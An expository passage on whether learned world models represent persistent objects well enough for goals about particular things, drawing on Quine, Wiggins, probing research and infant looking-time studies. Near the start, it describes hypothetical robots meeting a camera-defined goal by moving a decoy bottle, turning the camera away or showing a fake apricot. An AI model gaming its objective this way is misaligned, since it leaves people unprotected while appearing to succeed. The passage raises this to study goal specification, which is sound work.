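# Whether learned world models track persistent objects well enough to ground goals

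## World models, goals and the objects they are about

A world model is a learned system that predicts or generates what follows from a situation. Engineers train world models on text, recorded video or games, and a robot can use one to compare the likely results of several actions before it moves. Many goals people would give a robot concern particular objects, such as a borrowed cup or one patient's medicine. The robot's ability to pursue such a goal depends in part on whether its model represents the object over time, including while the object is hidden.

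Suppose a parent holds up a bottle of heart tablets and tells a household robot to keep it away from the child. Later the parent shuts the bottle in a low drawer. An empty bottle from the same pharmacy, with the same label, stands on the kitchen table. The robot's camera now shows only this harmless bottle.

The robot's designers could have turned the parent's words into a goal that no camera frame show such a bottle within the child's reach. The robot could meet that goal by moving the empty bottle to a high shelf or by turning the camera to the wall. *Environmental goals*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes the same gap with an apricot. The designers want an apricot on a plate, but the agent receives only video and a reward signal, and a sufficiently capable agent could earn the reward with a fake apricot or by putting a TV screen in front of the camera.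 The parent wants the tablets to be out of the child's reach. This is a goal over world states, because its success depends on how the world is and not on what a sensor shows. In the terms of *Agents over Cartesian world models*, an essay that separates an agent's actions, observations and internal states from the states of its environment, the camera goal is a function of the observations and the parent's goal is a function of the environment.

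A goal over world states can still be about a kind of thing rather than a particular object. "Keep every bottle of these tablets away from the child" covers the drawer as well as the table, so a robot with that goal would do roughly the right thing, provided its model still contains a bottle in the drawer after the drawer is shut. It would also confiscate the empty bottle, which does little harm. The looser goal "keep a bottle of these tablets away from the child" is worse, because the empty bottle on a high shelf satisfies it. The parent meant the particular bottle that was in the parent's hand, wherever it goes next and whatever happens to its label. A robot with this goal has to track that bottle into the drawer and tell it apart from the empty one if someone later puts the two side by side.

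The philosopher W. V. Quine drew the distinction between a kind and one thing in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (1956). "I want a sloop" can mean that there is a certain sloop that the speaker wants, or that the speaker wants "mere relief from slooplessness", which any sloop would bring. The difference lies in where the words "there is" stand. On Quine's pattern the looser kind goal and the goal about one thing come out as follows:

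- A kind: the goal is that there is an x such that x is a bottle of these tablets and x stays out of reach.
- One thing: there is an x such that x is a bottle of these tablets, and the goal is that x stays out of reach.

Quine also saw a difficulty with the form about one particular thing. Ralph suspects a man in a brown hat of being a spy. He does not suspect a man he once saw at the beach, and he has no idea that both are the same man, Ortcutt. Whether Ralph believes Ortcutt to be a spy then seems to depend on how one describes Ortcutt. A similar problem can arise for the robot in the kitchen. If its model has unconnected entries for "the bottle the parent held up" and "the bottle in the drawer", a goal attached to the first entry will not carry over to the second, even if both are for the same bottle.

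Narrowing the kind, for instance to bottles that have tablets in them, does not solve the problem, because the camera cannot see into a closed bottle. In *The Pointers Problem* the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that most of what people want raises the same difficulty. Human values depend on inferred things such as trees and cars, not on raw sense data, and on differences between things that look the same, such as a real smile and a fixed grin.

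Robotics researchers already have to distinguish one particular object from others of its kind. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (Lee, Mo and Han, 2025) starts from the fact that a standard robot policy treats "my cup" as "a cup". Its method matches about five photographs of the owner's cup against every cup in view, and a tracker carries the match from frame to frame. When a user requests a "cabinet" in a home with several, *ProCompNav* (2026) asks the user about features that divide the candidates until one remains. Both methods need a difference that someone can see or describe, such as a chip on the rim. The two medicine bottles look the same from the outside, so a robot would have to distinguish them by their history: one went into the drawer and the other never left the table. The instructions for the robot assistant in *CarryOn*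 (2026) come close to requiring this kind of evidence. They allow the assistant to treat a sighting as a known object only when position, role in the task and continuity of observation support it, and they forbid it to swap the requested object for an easier one.

### What counts as a world model

The usual formal definition comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, write it as a probability distribution:

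p_θ(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}, r_t | s_t, a_t)

Here s_t is the model's state at time t, a_t is the agent's action, o_{t+1} is the next observation, r_t is the reward, and θ stands for the learned parameters. Given the current state and an action, the model returns probabilities for what comes next.

Outside reinforcement learning, usage of the term "world model" varies widely. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) requires a model's predictions to support control, planning or a related use, so producing plausible video is not enough. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) requires only that a network internally represent the current state of the world in some nontrivial way, as when the network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner represents the robot's position on a simplified floor plan. The network need not predict what actions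 do. *General agents contain world models* (2025) counts as a world model any approximation of the environment's transition function, which gives the probabilities of passing from one state to another under each action, and proves that an agent able to achieve long sequences of goals must have one. The theorem takes the environment's states as given, so it leaves open whether a network represents those states in terms of lasting objects.

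In the broad sense, with or without actions, at least five kinds of system are world models:

- Language models learn by predicting the next token of a text, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it.
- Sequence models trained on board games learn by predicting the next move in the written record of a game, and their input contains no picture of the board.
- Video predictors that work in latent states learn by filling in hidden parts of a clip, where the thing to predict is an internal description of the missing part and not its pixels.
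- Video generators mostly learn by removing noise that engineers have added to a clip, with a text prompt or an opening image as a guide.
- Playable worlds learn by predicting the next frame from past frames and the player's latest action.

V-JEPA 2, a model from Meta, is a latent video predictor, meaning that it predicts descriptions of video rather than pixels. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained it on more than a million hours of internet video. Its designers chose to predict descriptions because a system that predicts pixels has to predict details nobody could foresee, such as the place of every leaf on a tree. The survey *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026) says that in practice a playable world takes continuing control, for example from a keyboard, while a video generator takes one instruction at the start. *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness*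 (2026) describes two playable worlds: GameNGen, which simulates a game from past frames and the player's actions, and Genie, which has to learn a set of possible actions itself.

None of the five training tasks includes a term for objects. Training may still reward keeping track of them indirectly, because a model that has lost track of the bottle will predict the wrong picture when someone opens the drawer again. But this incentive is weak in places. *Programmable World Model* (2026) notes that training for interactive video models checks that each frame looks plausible but does not explicitly require a persistent, structured state behind the frames. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes videos whose neighbouring frames fit together from videos that some possible course of events could have produced. If an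 object turns into a different one while off screen, the frames can still fit together even though no possible course of events explains them.

Even requiring the model to predict a possible course of events is not enough when two bottles look alike. Suppose the full bottle goes into the drawer and the model predicts that the empty one comes out. Every frame looks the same as if the full bottle had come out, so a training signal computed from frames can detect the swap only if the difference shows later, for example when someone tips the bottle and no tablets fall out.

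### Latent states, probes and interventions

Wu and colleagues distinguish the world itself, a camera's pictures of it, and the latent state, which is the set of internal numbers a model uses to summarize the situation from the pictures so far. Once the drawer is shut, the current picture contains no trace of the full bottle, so any record of the bottle that the robot's model still has must be in its latent state. These states are large. The V-JEPA 2 encoder, for example, turns a single frame into a 16 by 16 grid with 1,408 unlabelled numbers at each position, about 360,000 in all.

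The information a latent state should keep depends on how the state will be used. Kim (2026) argues in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* that a state can be good enough for forecasting observations and still lack distinctions that matter for choosing an action. For example, while nobody touches anything in the kitchen, a model that has lost track of which bottle holds the tablets will forecast the next few seconds as well as one that hasn't.

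An ontology is the set of things and properties a model uses to describe the world. One model might describe the kitchen as two bottles, each with a location and contents. Another might describe it as a list of locations, each with or without a bottle shape. Both descriptions can yield the same pictures, but when a bottle moves from the table to the drawer, the second shows only a bottle shape at one location and later at another. It has no entry for the bottle that the parent held up.

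Researchers cannot read a model's ontology directly from the numbers in its latent state, so they use probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict one fact from the latent state, such as whether the drawer contains a bottle. Researchers record the latent state in many situations where they know the answer, fit a simple function (usually linear) from the latent state to the answer, and test it on new situations. If it predicts well, the latent state contains that information.

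A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Li and colleagues describe a simple case in which the internal state has two parts, the fact is stored in one, and the rest of the network computes its output entirely from the other. A probe on the whole state will succeed, but erasing the fact would not change any output. This is plausible in practice because the state contains so many numbers that even a linear function can probably pick out some simple facts the network never uses. A probe can also succeed because the answer was already plain in the input. Li and colleagues therefore ask whether an equally simple probe works on the raw input, and they call a world model "learned" only if it does not. Correlations in the probe's training examples can also mislead. If shut drawers nearly always hold a bottle in those examples, a probe that seems to detect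 "bottle in drawer" may be detecting "drawer shut".

A causal intervention comes closer to testing whether the model uses a representation. The researcher changes part of the latent state, lets the model run on, and checks whether its behaviour changes accordingly. Li and colleagues cite a network that Radford and others trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracked the review's sentiment. Fixing that neuron at zero made the network's continuations negative, and fixing it at one made them positive. For the robot, the equivalent would be to change the recorded place of the full bottle from "drawer" to "shelf" and see whether the robot stops guarding the drawer. That would show that the record affects the plan, though other parts of the state may affect it too, just as the sentiment neuron alone does not determine the next character.

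### From a representation to a goal

Present methods for giving a world model a goal mostly go around individual objects. The robot version of V-JEPA 2, which Assran and colleagues trained further on under 62 hours of robot video, takes its goal as a photograph. It encodes the photograph as z_g and looks for the sequence of actions a_1, …, a_T that makes this quantity as small as possible:

‖P(a_1, …, a_T; s_k, z_k) − z_g‖₁

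P is the model's prediction of the encoded scene after T steps, starting from the arm's current position s_k and encoded image z_k. The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of numbers. The robot carries out the first action, takes a new picture and plans again. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) replaces the photograph with an instruction in words, which its system turns into target states in the latent space.

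When the goal is given as a photograph, the target is the photograph's encoding. Suppose the parent supplies a picture of the bottle of tablets on the top shelf. The empty bottle in the same place would give the same picture and therefore the same encoding, so the mismatch with the target would be just as small. A better encoder would not help, because the photograph does not show which bottle it is.

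To do better, a designer would need something in the model that tracks the full bottle from hand to drawer, and would need to make the goal depend on it. This raises two questions. The first is whether learned world models represent persistent objects, including whether they represent that a hidden object still exists, how many objects there are, and which later object is the same as which earlier one. The second is whether a goal could be attached to such a representation and stay attached as the model keeps learning, a problem known in AI alignment as ontology identification. A positive answer to one question doesn't guarantee a positive answer to the other. A model might track the bottle perfectly in a form that nobody can locate inside it, and a robot with a poor model might still guard the right bottle because someone has glued a radio tag to it.

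## What it means to follow one object over time

Following an object takes several abilities, and a system can have one while lacking another. The simplest is object permanence, the ability to represent that an object still exists while it is out of sight. If the robot's model keeps the entry "drawer: not empty" after the parent shuts the drawer, the model has a thin form of object permanence. But it lacks individuation, the ability to tell how many distinct objects there are and where one ends and another begins, because the entry would be the same for one bottle as for five.

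People also sometimes leave open how many objects they have seen. Xu and Carey (1996), in *Infants' Metaphysics*, give the example of someone who sees a leaf on the sidewalk on the way to class and a leaf at roughly the same spot on the way back. That person has too little evidence to tell whether there was one leaf or two. Xu and Carey think ten-month-old infants may be in a similar position when a toy duck and a ball come out alternately from behind a screen. The infants may register an object on one side and then an object on the other, without taking them to be one object or two.

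The robot could also keep a count, so that its entry reads "drawer: two bottles". If someone then moves one bottle to each of two shelves, the robot changes its entries to "upper shelf: one bottle" and "lower shelf: one bottle". The counts and places are correct, but the entries don't record which shelf holds the bottle that lay on the left of the drawer. This robot can individuate bottles but can't track their numerical identity as they move. Numerical identity means being the very same object at two times, rather than merely looking the same.

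A tracker that follows a bottle across the kitchen from frame to frame represents numerical identity through movement. But if it recognizes the bottle by its label, it does not represent numerical identity through change of properties. It will lose the bottle when the label comes off in the sink, and it may create a new entry for a bare bottle.

A system could have all four abilities and still make bad predictions about hidden things. If a bowl of ice is left in a warm, closed room for two hours, a model that stores the last view of each object and restores it when the door opens will predict the right number of ice cubes in the right bowl, but all of them still frozen. To predict correctly, a model has to represent the ice melting while it is out of view. Identity through change is also harder to track when no camera recorded the change. The model can connect the water in the bowl with the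 earlier ice only by inferring what two hours of warmth did.

### The same what?

Xu and Carey point out that "How many are there in a pack of cards?" has no definite answer, since it could be fifty-two cards, four suits or billions of molecules. The question becomes definite once someone names a sortal, a concept such as card, cup or dog that determines what counts as one such thing and what counts as the same one later. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sortals* (2025), Max Freund and Richard Grandy trace the pack of cards example to Gottlob Frege in 1884. They also quote Spinoza's remark of 1674 that a person holding a penny and a dollar will not think of the number two without calling both of them coins. They add that philosophers have never agreed on exactly what makes a concept a sortal. "Red" is a standard example of a concept that is not one. The top half of a red cup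 is red and so is the bottom half, so on one common view there is no useful answer to how many red things are on a table.

Questions about identity over time need a sortal as well. When a caterpillar turns into a butterfly, Xu and Carey write, it is the same animal but not the same caterpillar. This can make it look as if one thing could be the same as another under one concept and different from it under a second. The philosopher David Wiggins argued against that in 1967. Wiggins, in *Identity and Spatio-Temporal Continuity*, accepts that anyone who hears "a is the same as b" should ask "the same what?", but denies that different sortals can give conflicting answers. The proof is short:

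- Suppose that a is the same f as b, and that a is also a g.
- By Leibniz's Law, whatever is true of a is true of b, since they are one thing.
- It is true of a that it is the same g as a.
- So this is true of b as well, and b is the same g as a.

Wiggins explains apparent counterexamples partly by tense. Sir John Doe, the Lord Mayor of London, is not now a boy, but he was once the boy John Doe whom his school thought a dunce. "Boy" is a phase sortal, which applies to a thing for part of its existence, while "human being" applies to it throughout. On this account "caterpillar" is also a phase sortal, and a single animal lives through both the caterpillar and butterfly phases. The choice of concept matters in practice for a robot whose goal is to look after the caterpillar. If its model has entries only for caterpillars and butterflies, with nothing connecting them, the goal no longer refers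 to anything in the model once the animal changes form.

Wiggins describes a case that needs a different reply. A visitor glues the fragments of a broken jug together as a coffee pot. The coffee pot seems to be the same collection of bits as the jug, but not the same utensil. A friend who had lent the jug would not get it back by receiving the coffee pot. Freund and Grandy describe a common solution to such puzzles, which is to distinguish being a thing from making it up. The bits made up the jug and later the coffee pot, but they are identical with neither.

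### Why a continuous path is not enough

Xu and Carey treat place and time as the most basic criteria for physical objects in general. One object cannot be in two places at once, and two objects cannot fill the same space at once. An object also moves along a continuous path, so if no such path joins two appearances, there must have been two objects. These rules apply to a bottle and a dog alike, and people can use them without knowing what kind of thing is moving.

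A continuous path does not always show that an object still exists. Xu and Carey borrow a case from the philosopher Eli Hirsch, in which a junk car goes into a crusher. An observer could follow the material without a break from the car to the resulting lump of metal and plastic, yet most people would say that the car ceased to exist at some point. They think of death similarly, saying that the person is gone even though the body remains.

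Philosophers disagree about whether a car survives being crushed. Mooney, in *Criteria of Identity Without Sortals*, argues that it survives as a block of scrap, much as a child survives growing up but is no longer a child. The disagreement is between two rules for deciding when a series of momentary states belongs to one object, both of which require the series to be continuous. The rule that Mooney adapts from Hirsch also requires every state to be of the same basic kind, so the series ends when the car is crushed. Mooney's own rule instead requires each state to lead to whichever available state resembles it most, with a shared kind outweighing any other resemblance. After the crushing no car is left, so the series continues with the scrap. A person who asks for the car back will not be satisfied with the block, so the goal has to include the sortal "car" even if Mooney is right.

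Mooney also requires more than continuity, because of cases like a tree with only a trunk and one small branch. The tree and its trunk are different things, but they overlap almost completely. A series of states could therefore switch from the tree to the trunk and back, with each switch no more abrupt than a branch snapping off. An object tracker can make a similar mistake if it starts by following a bottle and ends up following the bottle and the hand holding it as one object.

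It is hard to find a better criterion than continuity. Similarity fails because one object can change its appearance and two objects can look alike. Which changes matter also depends on the kind of object. Xu and Carey note that a plant can differ in size between two sightings and still be the same plant, while a chair cannot, and that a hand can change shape drastically but a toaster cannot. An infant has to learn these facts, and it can learn that hands change shape only if it can already follow one hand through the change. Xu and Carey suggest that continuity may provide this starting point. Sameness of material also fails as a general rule. Freund and Grandy observe that if someone pulls down a garage and builds a treehouse from the boards, it is no longer the same building.

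Continuity may not be necessary. Langtry (1975), in *Similarity, Continuity and Survival*, defends the view that an object can go out of existence and come back later. A watch that a repairer takes apart and reassembles might be an example, although one could also say that it existed in pieces all along.

### A ship, a duplicate and a copied file

The ship of Theseus is the best-known puzzle about identity through change. The crew gradually replaces every plank, while someone collects the old planks and finally builds a second ship from them. The two ships are easy to tell apart, and one could track every plank and both hulls without a gap, but this doesn't settle which ship is the one Theseus sailed. If a ship survives gradual repair, as a car survives a change of tyres and battery, then it is the repaired ship. But a museum that wants the timber Theseus stood on should take the ship built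 from the old planks. A world model could have a perfect record of every plank and still not determine which ship a goal refers to, so whoever sets the goal has to specify it.

A perfect duplicate raises a different problem. Freund and Grandy recount a thought experiment that Max Black published in 1952, about a universe containing two spheres alike in colour, weight, composition and every other internal property. They are still two spheres, so being the same object can't consist in having the same internal properties. Similarly, a borrower who breaks a cup and gives back an exact duplicate has not returned the cup, even if the lender never finds out or doesn't care. Like the two medicine bottles, the cup and its duplicate can be told apart only by their histories.

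"The same file" can mean the same text or the same stored record. Freund and Grandy make this distinction with buses. Two people who rode route 56, one at 10:25 and one at 12:30, took the same bus if "bus" means the route, but different buses if it means the particular run. Copying a file leaves one text and two stored records. When a computer moves a file to another disk, it usually writes a copy and then deletes the original. No stored record travels along a continuous path, but people don't think the file has been lost. For the goal "keep my thesis safe", any copy will do. The goal "erase that photograph" covers every copy. An investigator who needs the original record, with its traces of when someone wrote it, cannot use a copy.

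### Three cups

A model that mixes up the two medicine bottles can still predict the right pictures if none of them shows the difference between the bottles. In a simpler example, three identical cups stand at left, middle and right positions. Someone touches the left cup and asks a robot to keep track of it. People then swap pairs of cups, and a camera takes a picture whenever the cups are at rest.

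An unlabelled state lists only which positions hold a cup. With 1 for a position that holds one, the unlabelled state is always (1, 1, 1). A labelled state also records which cup is where. If the cups are a, b and c, there are six labelled states, one for each order, and the starting state is (a, b, c). The statement "the cup I touched first is on the left" is then true in some labelled states and false in others:

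- In (a, b, c) it is true.
- In (b, a, c), after a swap of the left and middle cups, it is false.

Both labelled states have the same unlabelled state, (1, 1, 1), but the statement is true in one and false in the other. Its truth therefore cannot be computed from the unlabelled state, even with a more powerful network or a better probe. A goal defined on the unlabelled state would count as met both before and after the swap, or at neither time.

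The statement is a function of the labelled state, and it is also a function of the history, if the history includes the touch and the swaps. Let p_t be the position of the touched cup after t swaps, and let σ_t be the next swap, written as a rule that takes each old position to its new one. Then:

p_{t+1} = σ_t(p_t)

If people swap the left and middle cups and then the middle and right cups, the touched cup goes from left to middle to right. For this goal, the robot needs only p, not names for all three cups. The pictures taken between swaps would not be enough, since they all look alike.

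A model that has only the unlabelled state still predicts every one of those pictures correctly. The same is true in a larger example with a fourth position, where one place is always empty and people can also move a cup into the gap. There are now 4 unlabelled states and 24 labelled ones, but the next pattern of full and empty places still depends only on the present pattern and the move, so the labels never help to predict a picture. Labels wouldn't help to predict a continuous film either. A model would need the place and velocity of each cup, but an unordered collection of places and velocities would be enough.

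So a model can predict every future image correctly and still lack the information the goal requires. This would no longer be true if one of the cups covered a ball, as in the shell game.

### How people keep the labels

People can follow one object among others that look just like it, and psychologists have two related accounts of how they do it. One is the object file, proposed by Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs in *The Reviewing of Object Files* (1992). *Probing the language of perception* (Caulfield, Halberda and Green, 2026) defines an object file as a perceptual representation that keeps referring to an object over time and retains information about the features it has or recently had. Kahneman and colleagues briefly showed letters inside boxes that then moved. Seeing a letter normally affects how people respond to the same letter a moment later, and in these experiments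 the effect moved with the box rather than staying where the letter had appeared. An object file therefore contains more than the labelled state of the cups, because it connects a particular thing with its features and can keep that connection while the thing moves.

The other account, by the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, concerns how a file stays connected to the right object. In *Visual indexes, preconceptual objects, and situated vision*, Pylyshyn (2001) argues that a description cannot maintain this connection. A person can pick out one speck among countless identical specks on a beach, although any description of it would fit the others too. Pylyshyn therefore proposes that early vision has four or five visual indexes, which work like the word "that" or like pointers in a computer. Each attaches to a visible thing and stays attached as the thing moves or changes. The number p in the cup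 example is such a pointer. Unlike Kahneman and colleagues, Pylyshyn holds that the index does not use the contents of the object file to follow its object.

The main evidence comes from multiple object tracking. A person sees between eight and 24 identical shapes on a screen, and a few flash to mark them as targets. All the shapes then move unpredictably for about ten seconds, and the person has to identify the targets. In the original experiments, people could follow up to five targets among ten shapes, with more than 85% of their answers correct. Pylyshyn and a colleague simulated an observer who visits the targets one at a time, stores each location and later returns to the shape nearest that location. When tested on the paths the shapes had actually taken, the simulated observer often switched to the wrong shape and did much worse than people. Pylyshyn accepts that other explanations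 are possible, such as several beams of attention working in parallel.

People can also track a target through some disappearances. They kept tracking one that vanished gradually along an edge and reappeared the same way, as an object does when it passes behind a surface. They did much worse when targets blinked out, or shrank to a point and grew back, even though these targets returned at the same time and place as those that vanished gradually. In other experiments, people failed to notice that a target had changed colour or shape while it was hidden behind something. This would be expected if following an object and recording its features are separate processes.

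An observer can succeed at this task without knowing which target is which. *Some puzzling findings in multiple object tracking* (2004) reports that people are poor at recalling the identity of targets they have tracked successfully. Confusing two targets with each other doesn't affect the final answer, whereas confusing a target with another shape makes it wrong. With five targets among ten shapes, there are 252 ways to choose which five places hold targets, but 30,240 ways to say which target is at which of them. A perfect score requires only knowing which places hold targets, which would not be enough for a parent who has to keep two children's medicines apart.

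The gap between tracking targets and identifying them is hard to reconcile with Pylyshyn's theory, which gives each target its own index. Ayare and Srivastava (2024), in *Multiple Object Tracking Without Pre-attentive Indexing*, propose an account of tracking without such indexes. How people track multiple objects is more controversial than whether they can.

Even if visual indexes exist, they would not be enough to keep track of the bottle in the drawer. Pylyshyn describes the things they follow as less than full individual objects, because identifying a particular table or person over time also requires a sortal. An index might follow the car all the way through the crusher. It also stops referring to its object once the object leaves view, except during short interruptions such as a pass behind a screen. A parent who goes back for the tablets the next morning has to remember what went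 into the drawer and assume that nobody has moved it since.

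## What infants expect of hidden objects

Infants cannot say whether they think a hidden object still exists, so psychologists infer it from where infants look and what they reach for. The two measures often put the start of this understanding several months apart, and psychologists have argued since the 1980s about which is more reliable. The experiments are still a well-developed way to test object permanence and individuation separately in subjects that cannot answer questions, and researchers have borrowed their design to test video models.

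### How a looking-time experiment works

The main method is violation of expectation. As Baillargeon, Li and colleagues (2009), in *An Account of Infants' Physical Reasoning*, describe it, infants see one event that fits a certain expectation and another that violates it. If they look reliably longer at the violation, and controls exclude other reasons for this, researchers conclude that the infants had the expectation. An experiment usually has four parts:

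- Familiarization: the infant repeatedly watches an ordinary version of the event. In the stricter form, habituation, this goes on until looking time has dropped, typically by half.
- Test: the infant sees a possible and an impossible outcome, usually in alternation.
- Measurement: observers who cannot see the stage press a button for as long as the infant looks at it. A trial typically ends when the infant looks away for two seconds.
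- Baseline: infants see the same final displays without the events that lead up to them, because they may simply like one display better.

The baseline matters because infants often look longer at two different toys than at one. Let U be the looking time for the unexpected outcome and E the looking time for the expected one. The useful quantity is then a difference between two differences:

shift = (U_test − E_test) − (U_baseline − E_baseline)

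A positive shift means the preceding events drew the infants' attention towards the unexpected outcome. Infants who initially preferred the expected display can show a clear shift and still look equally long at both outcomes in the test.

In *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985) used a control experiment instead of a baseline. They tested 21 infants aged 4 months 24 days to 5 months 26 days. A hinged wooden screen swung back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until the infants habituated. The experimenters then stood a yellow box behind it. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped against it at 120 degrees and swung back. In the impossible event, the screen swung through the full 180 degrees as if the box had gone, then returned to reveal it intact. The experimenters produced the illusion with a one-way mirror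 and a second, identical stage.

The infants looked longer at the impossible event in all three pairs of trials, whichever event came first (F(1,83) = 13.66, p = 0.0004). A preference for novelty should have made them look longer at the shorter movement, because the impossible event used the full swing, which had already bored them. In the control experiment, 22 other infants saw the same two movements with the box to one side, out of the screen's path. They had no overall preference (p = 0.42), although those who saw the full swing first looked longer at it in the first pair of trials. Baillargeon (1987) used the same method with even younger infants in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, and some aged three and a half months also looked longer at the impossible event.

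An infant will find the full swing odd only if it represents a solid object that is still behind the screen in the same place. The infant doesn't have to represent which box it is, since a screen passing through any other box would be just as odd. The drawbridge task therefore tests object permanence and some knowledge about solid things, but not individuation or identity.

### Looking and reaching

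The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had dated object permanence much later, based on how infants search for hidden objects. If someone covers an attractive toy with a cloth, infants younger than about nine months do not lift the cloth, although they can lift cloths and grasp toys. Piaget concluded that an object stops existing for them when it disappears. Infants who have begun to search make a different mistake, called the A-not-B error. After finding a toy at place A, they look for it there again even though they have just watched someone hide it at place B.

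*Where's the cookie?*, a study of monkeys, gives the ages on Piaget's scale at which children can find hidden objects. They begin to search at 8 to 12 months. Between 12 and 18 months they can find a toy after watching someone hide it in several places in turn. They become able to work out where a toy went when someone moved it out of their sight only between 18 and 24 months. A child would need this last ability to find the tablets after a parent carried them in a closed bag to the drawer.

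Infants' looking and searching give different results on the A-not-B task. *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task* notes that eight-month-olds look longer when someone retrieves an object from the wrong one of two places, yet nine-month-olds often search the wrong place themselves.

Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman thought that young infants probably fail to search for a toy under a cloth because they can't yet combine the two actions required, removing the cloth and then grasping the toy. Infants start to combine actions in this way only at about nine months. If that were the whole explanation, younger infants should search normally when the task requires no such combination. Shinskey (2002), in *Infants' Object Search*, gave infants of six and ten months visible and hidden objects that they could retrieve with little or no skill at combining actions. The six-month-olds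 still searched significantly less for the hidden ones. Shinskey, Bogartz and Poirier (2000) also found no support for the action explanation, and they consider their results consistent with young infants lacking object permanence. There is some evidence that young infants do have object permanence. In a 1972 experiment by Bower and Wishart, five-month-olds reached for an object after the room had gone dark. But, as Baillargeon and colleagues acknowledge, those infants could have been completing a reach that they began in the light.

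Another possibility is that representations of hidden objects vary in strength. Shinskey and Munakata found in *Familiarity Breeds Searching* that infants, who usually prefer new objects, reach more for familiar ones when the objects are hidden. This would make sense if a familiar toy leaves a stronger representation than a new one. A weak representation might be enough to make an infant look longer but not enough to guide a reach. This explanation fits Shinskey's six-month-olds better than the action explanation does. If it is right, there is no simple yes-or-no answer to whether five-month-olds have object permanence. Similarly, a trace of the bottle in a robot's latent state might affect its model's predictions without affecting its plan.

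### One object or two

Testing individuation requires an event in which the number of objects is in doubt. Bower claimed that five-month-olds noticed when a toy rabbit went behind a screen and a ball came out, because the switch disturbed their eye movements. Other laboratories failed to replicate this effect at 5, 9 or even 18 months. Xu and Carey add that surprise at the switch would not show that infants inferred two objects, because they might think that one object had changed its appearance.

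Spelke and Kestenbaum devised a better test in 1986, with two screens and a gap between them. In the continuous version, a cylinder passes behind the left screen, crosses the gap, passes behind the right screen and comes out. In the discontinuous version, a cylinder disappears behind the left screen, nothing crosses the gap, and an identical cylinder comes out from behind the right screen. Adults report one object in the first case and two in the second. The experimenters then take the screens away and show either one cylinder or two.

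*Spatiotemporal continuity, smoothness of motion and object identity in infancy* (Spelke, Kestenbaum and colleagues, 1995) reports two such experiments, with 24 and 47 infants about four months old. In both, infants who had watched the continuous event preferred the two-cylinder display more strongly than infants who had watched the discontinuous one, so the empty gap affected their preference. Comparisons with a control group that had seen neither event were less consistent. Only the discontinuous group differed reliably from the controls in the first experiment, and only the continuous group did in the second. Spelke and colleagues therefore draw no strong conclusion about how many objects the infants thought there were. Later summaries of this work, including Xu and Carey's, tend to state stronger conclusions.

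Xu and Carey got a clearer result with ten-month-olds. In their first experiment, identical toys came out at the far sides of two screens, and nothing crossed the gap between the screens. Infants then looked longer at one toy than at two, as they should if they expected two. Twelve other infants watched a single toy travel back and forth across the gap, and they looked longer at two toys. Xu and Carey note that the second result may only reflect the novelty of seeing two toys.

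The remaining experiments used a single wide screen, with two different toys, such as the duck and the ball, coming out alternately on its two sides. An adult infers that there are at least two toys because they are different kinds of object. In some conditions the infants also saw both toys together at the start, so they didn't need to compare them to know there were two. The table gives mean looking times in seconds for one-toy and two-toy outcomes, with the shift towards the one-toy outcome in the last column.

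| Experiment and evidence for two toys | Age (months) | Infants | Baseline: one / two | Test: one / two | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nothing crosses the gap | 10 | 12 | 3.8 / 4.7 | 9.3 / 7.5 | +2.7 |
| 2. Different kinds | 10 | 16 | 8.3 / 11.7 | 7.3 / 10.3 | +0.4 |
| 2. Both toys seen at once | 10 | 16 | 8.3 / 11.7 | 6.7 / 6.8 | +3.3 |
| 3. Different kinds, longer views | 10 | 16 | 8.3 / 11.7 | 6.4 / 9.4 | +0.4 |
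| 4. Different kinds, familiar objects, full habituation | 10 | 12 | 6.8 / 8.9 | 5.6 / 7.0 | +0.7 |
| 4. Both objects seen at once | 10 | 12 | 7.2 / 9.7 | 7.7 / 7.0 | +3.2 |
| 5. Different kinds, familiar objects | 10 | 16 | 6.6 / 9.1 | 6.9 / 10.7 | −1.3 |
| 5. Different kinds, familiar objects | 12 | 16 | 8.1 / 11.5 | 8.7 / 7.7 | +4.4 |

The groups are small, but the pattern is consistent. Ten-month-olds' looking times shift by about three seconds when place and movement show that there are two objects, but hardly at all, or in the wrong direction, when only a difference in kind shows it. Twelve-month-olds succeed with a difference in kind alone. The younger infants noticed that the toys looked different but did not conclude that there were two. In the third experiment, infants who saw a duck come out every time soon lost interest, while those who saw a duck and a ball in turn kept looking.

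Xu and Carey take this as evidence that infants start with one general sortal, roughly "physical object", and acquire sortals such as "ball" and "bottle" near the end of the first year. Infants begin to understand words at about the same age. Parents reported that 11 of 13 twelve-month-olds understood at least two of the words "ball", "bottle", "book" and "cup", while 13 of 23 ten-month-olds understood at most one. In a later experiment by Xu, nine-month-olds succeeded when the experimenter named each toy as it appeared.

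Studies of reaching support the same timetable. In *Bases for Object Individuation in Infancy* (Van de Walle, Carey and Prevor, 2000), infants aged 10 to 12 months saw one or two objects go into an opaque box and could then reach inside. The box was empty by the end, and the researchers measured how long infants kept feeling for an object that should still have been there. At around their first birthday, infants began to search for a second object based on a difference in kind, such as that between a toy telephone and a toy book.

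### Earlier successes

Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998), in *Object Individuation in Infancy*, suspected that the ten-month-olds had made the right inference but failed at a later step. In that step, which they call event mapping, an infant has to recall the earlier event and compare it with a new scene after the screen goes away. Event monitoring is easier because the infant only has to judge whether successive parts of a single event fit together.

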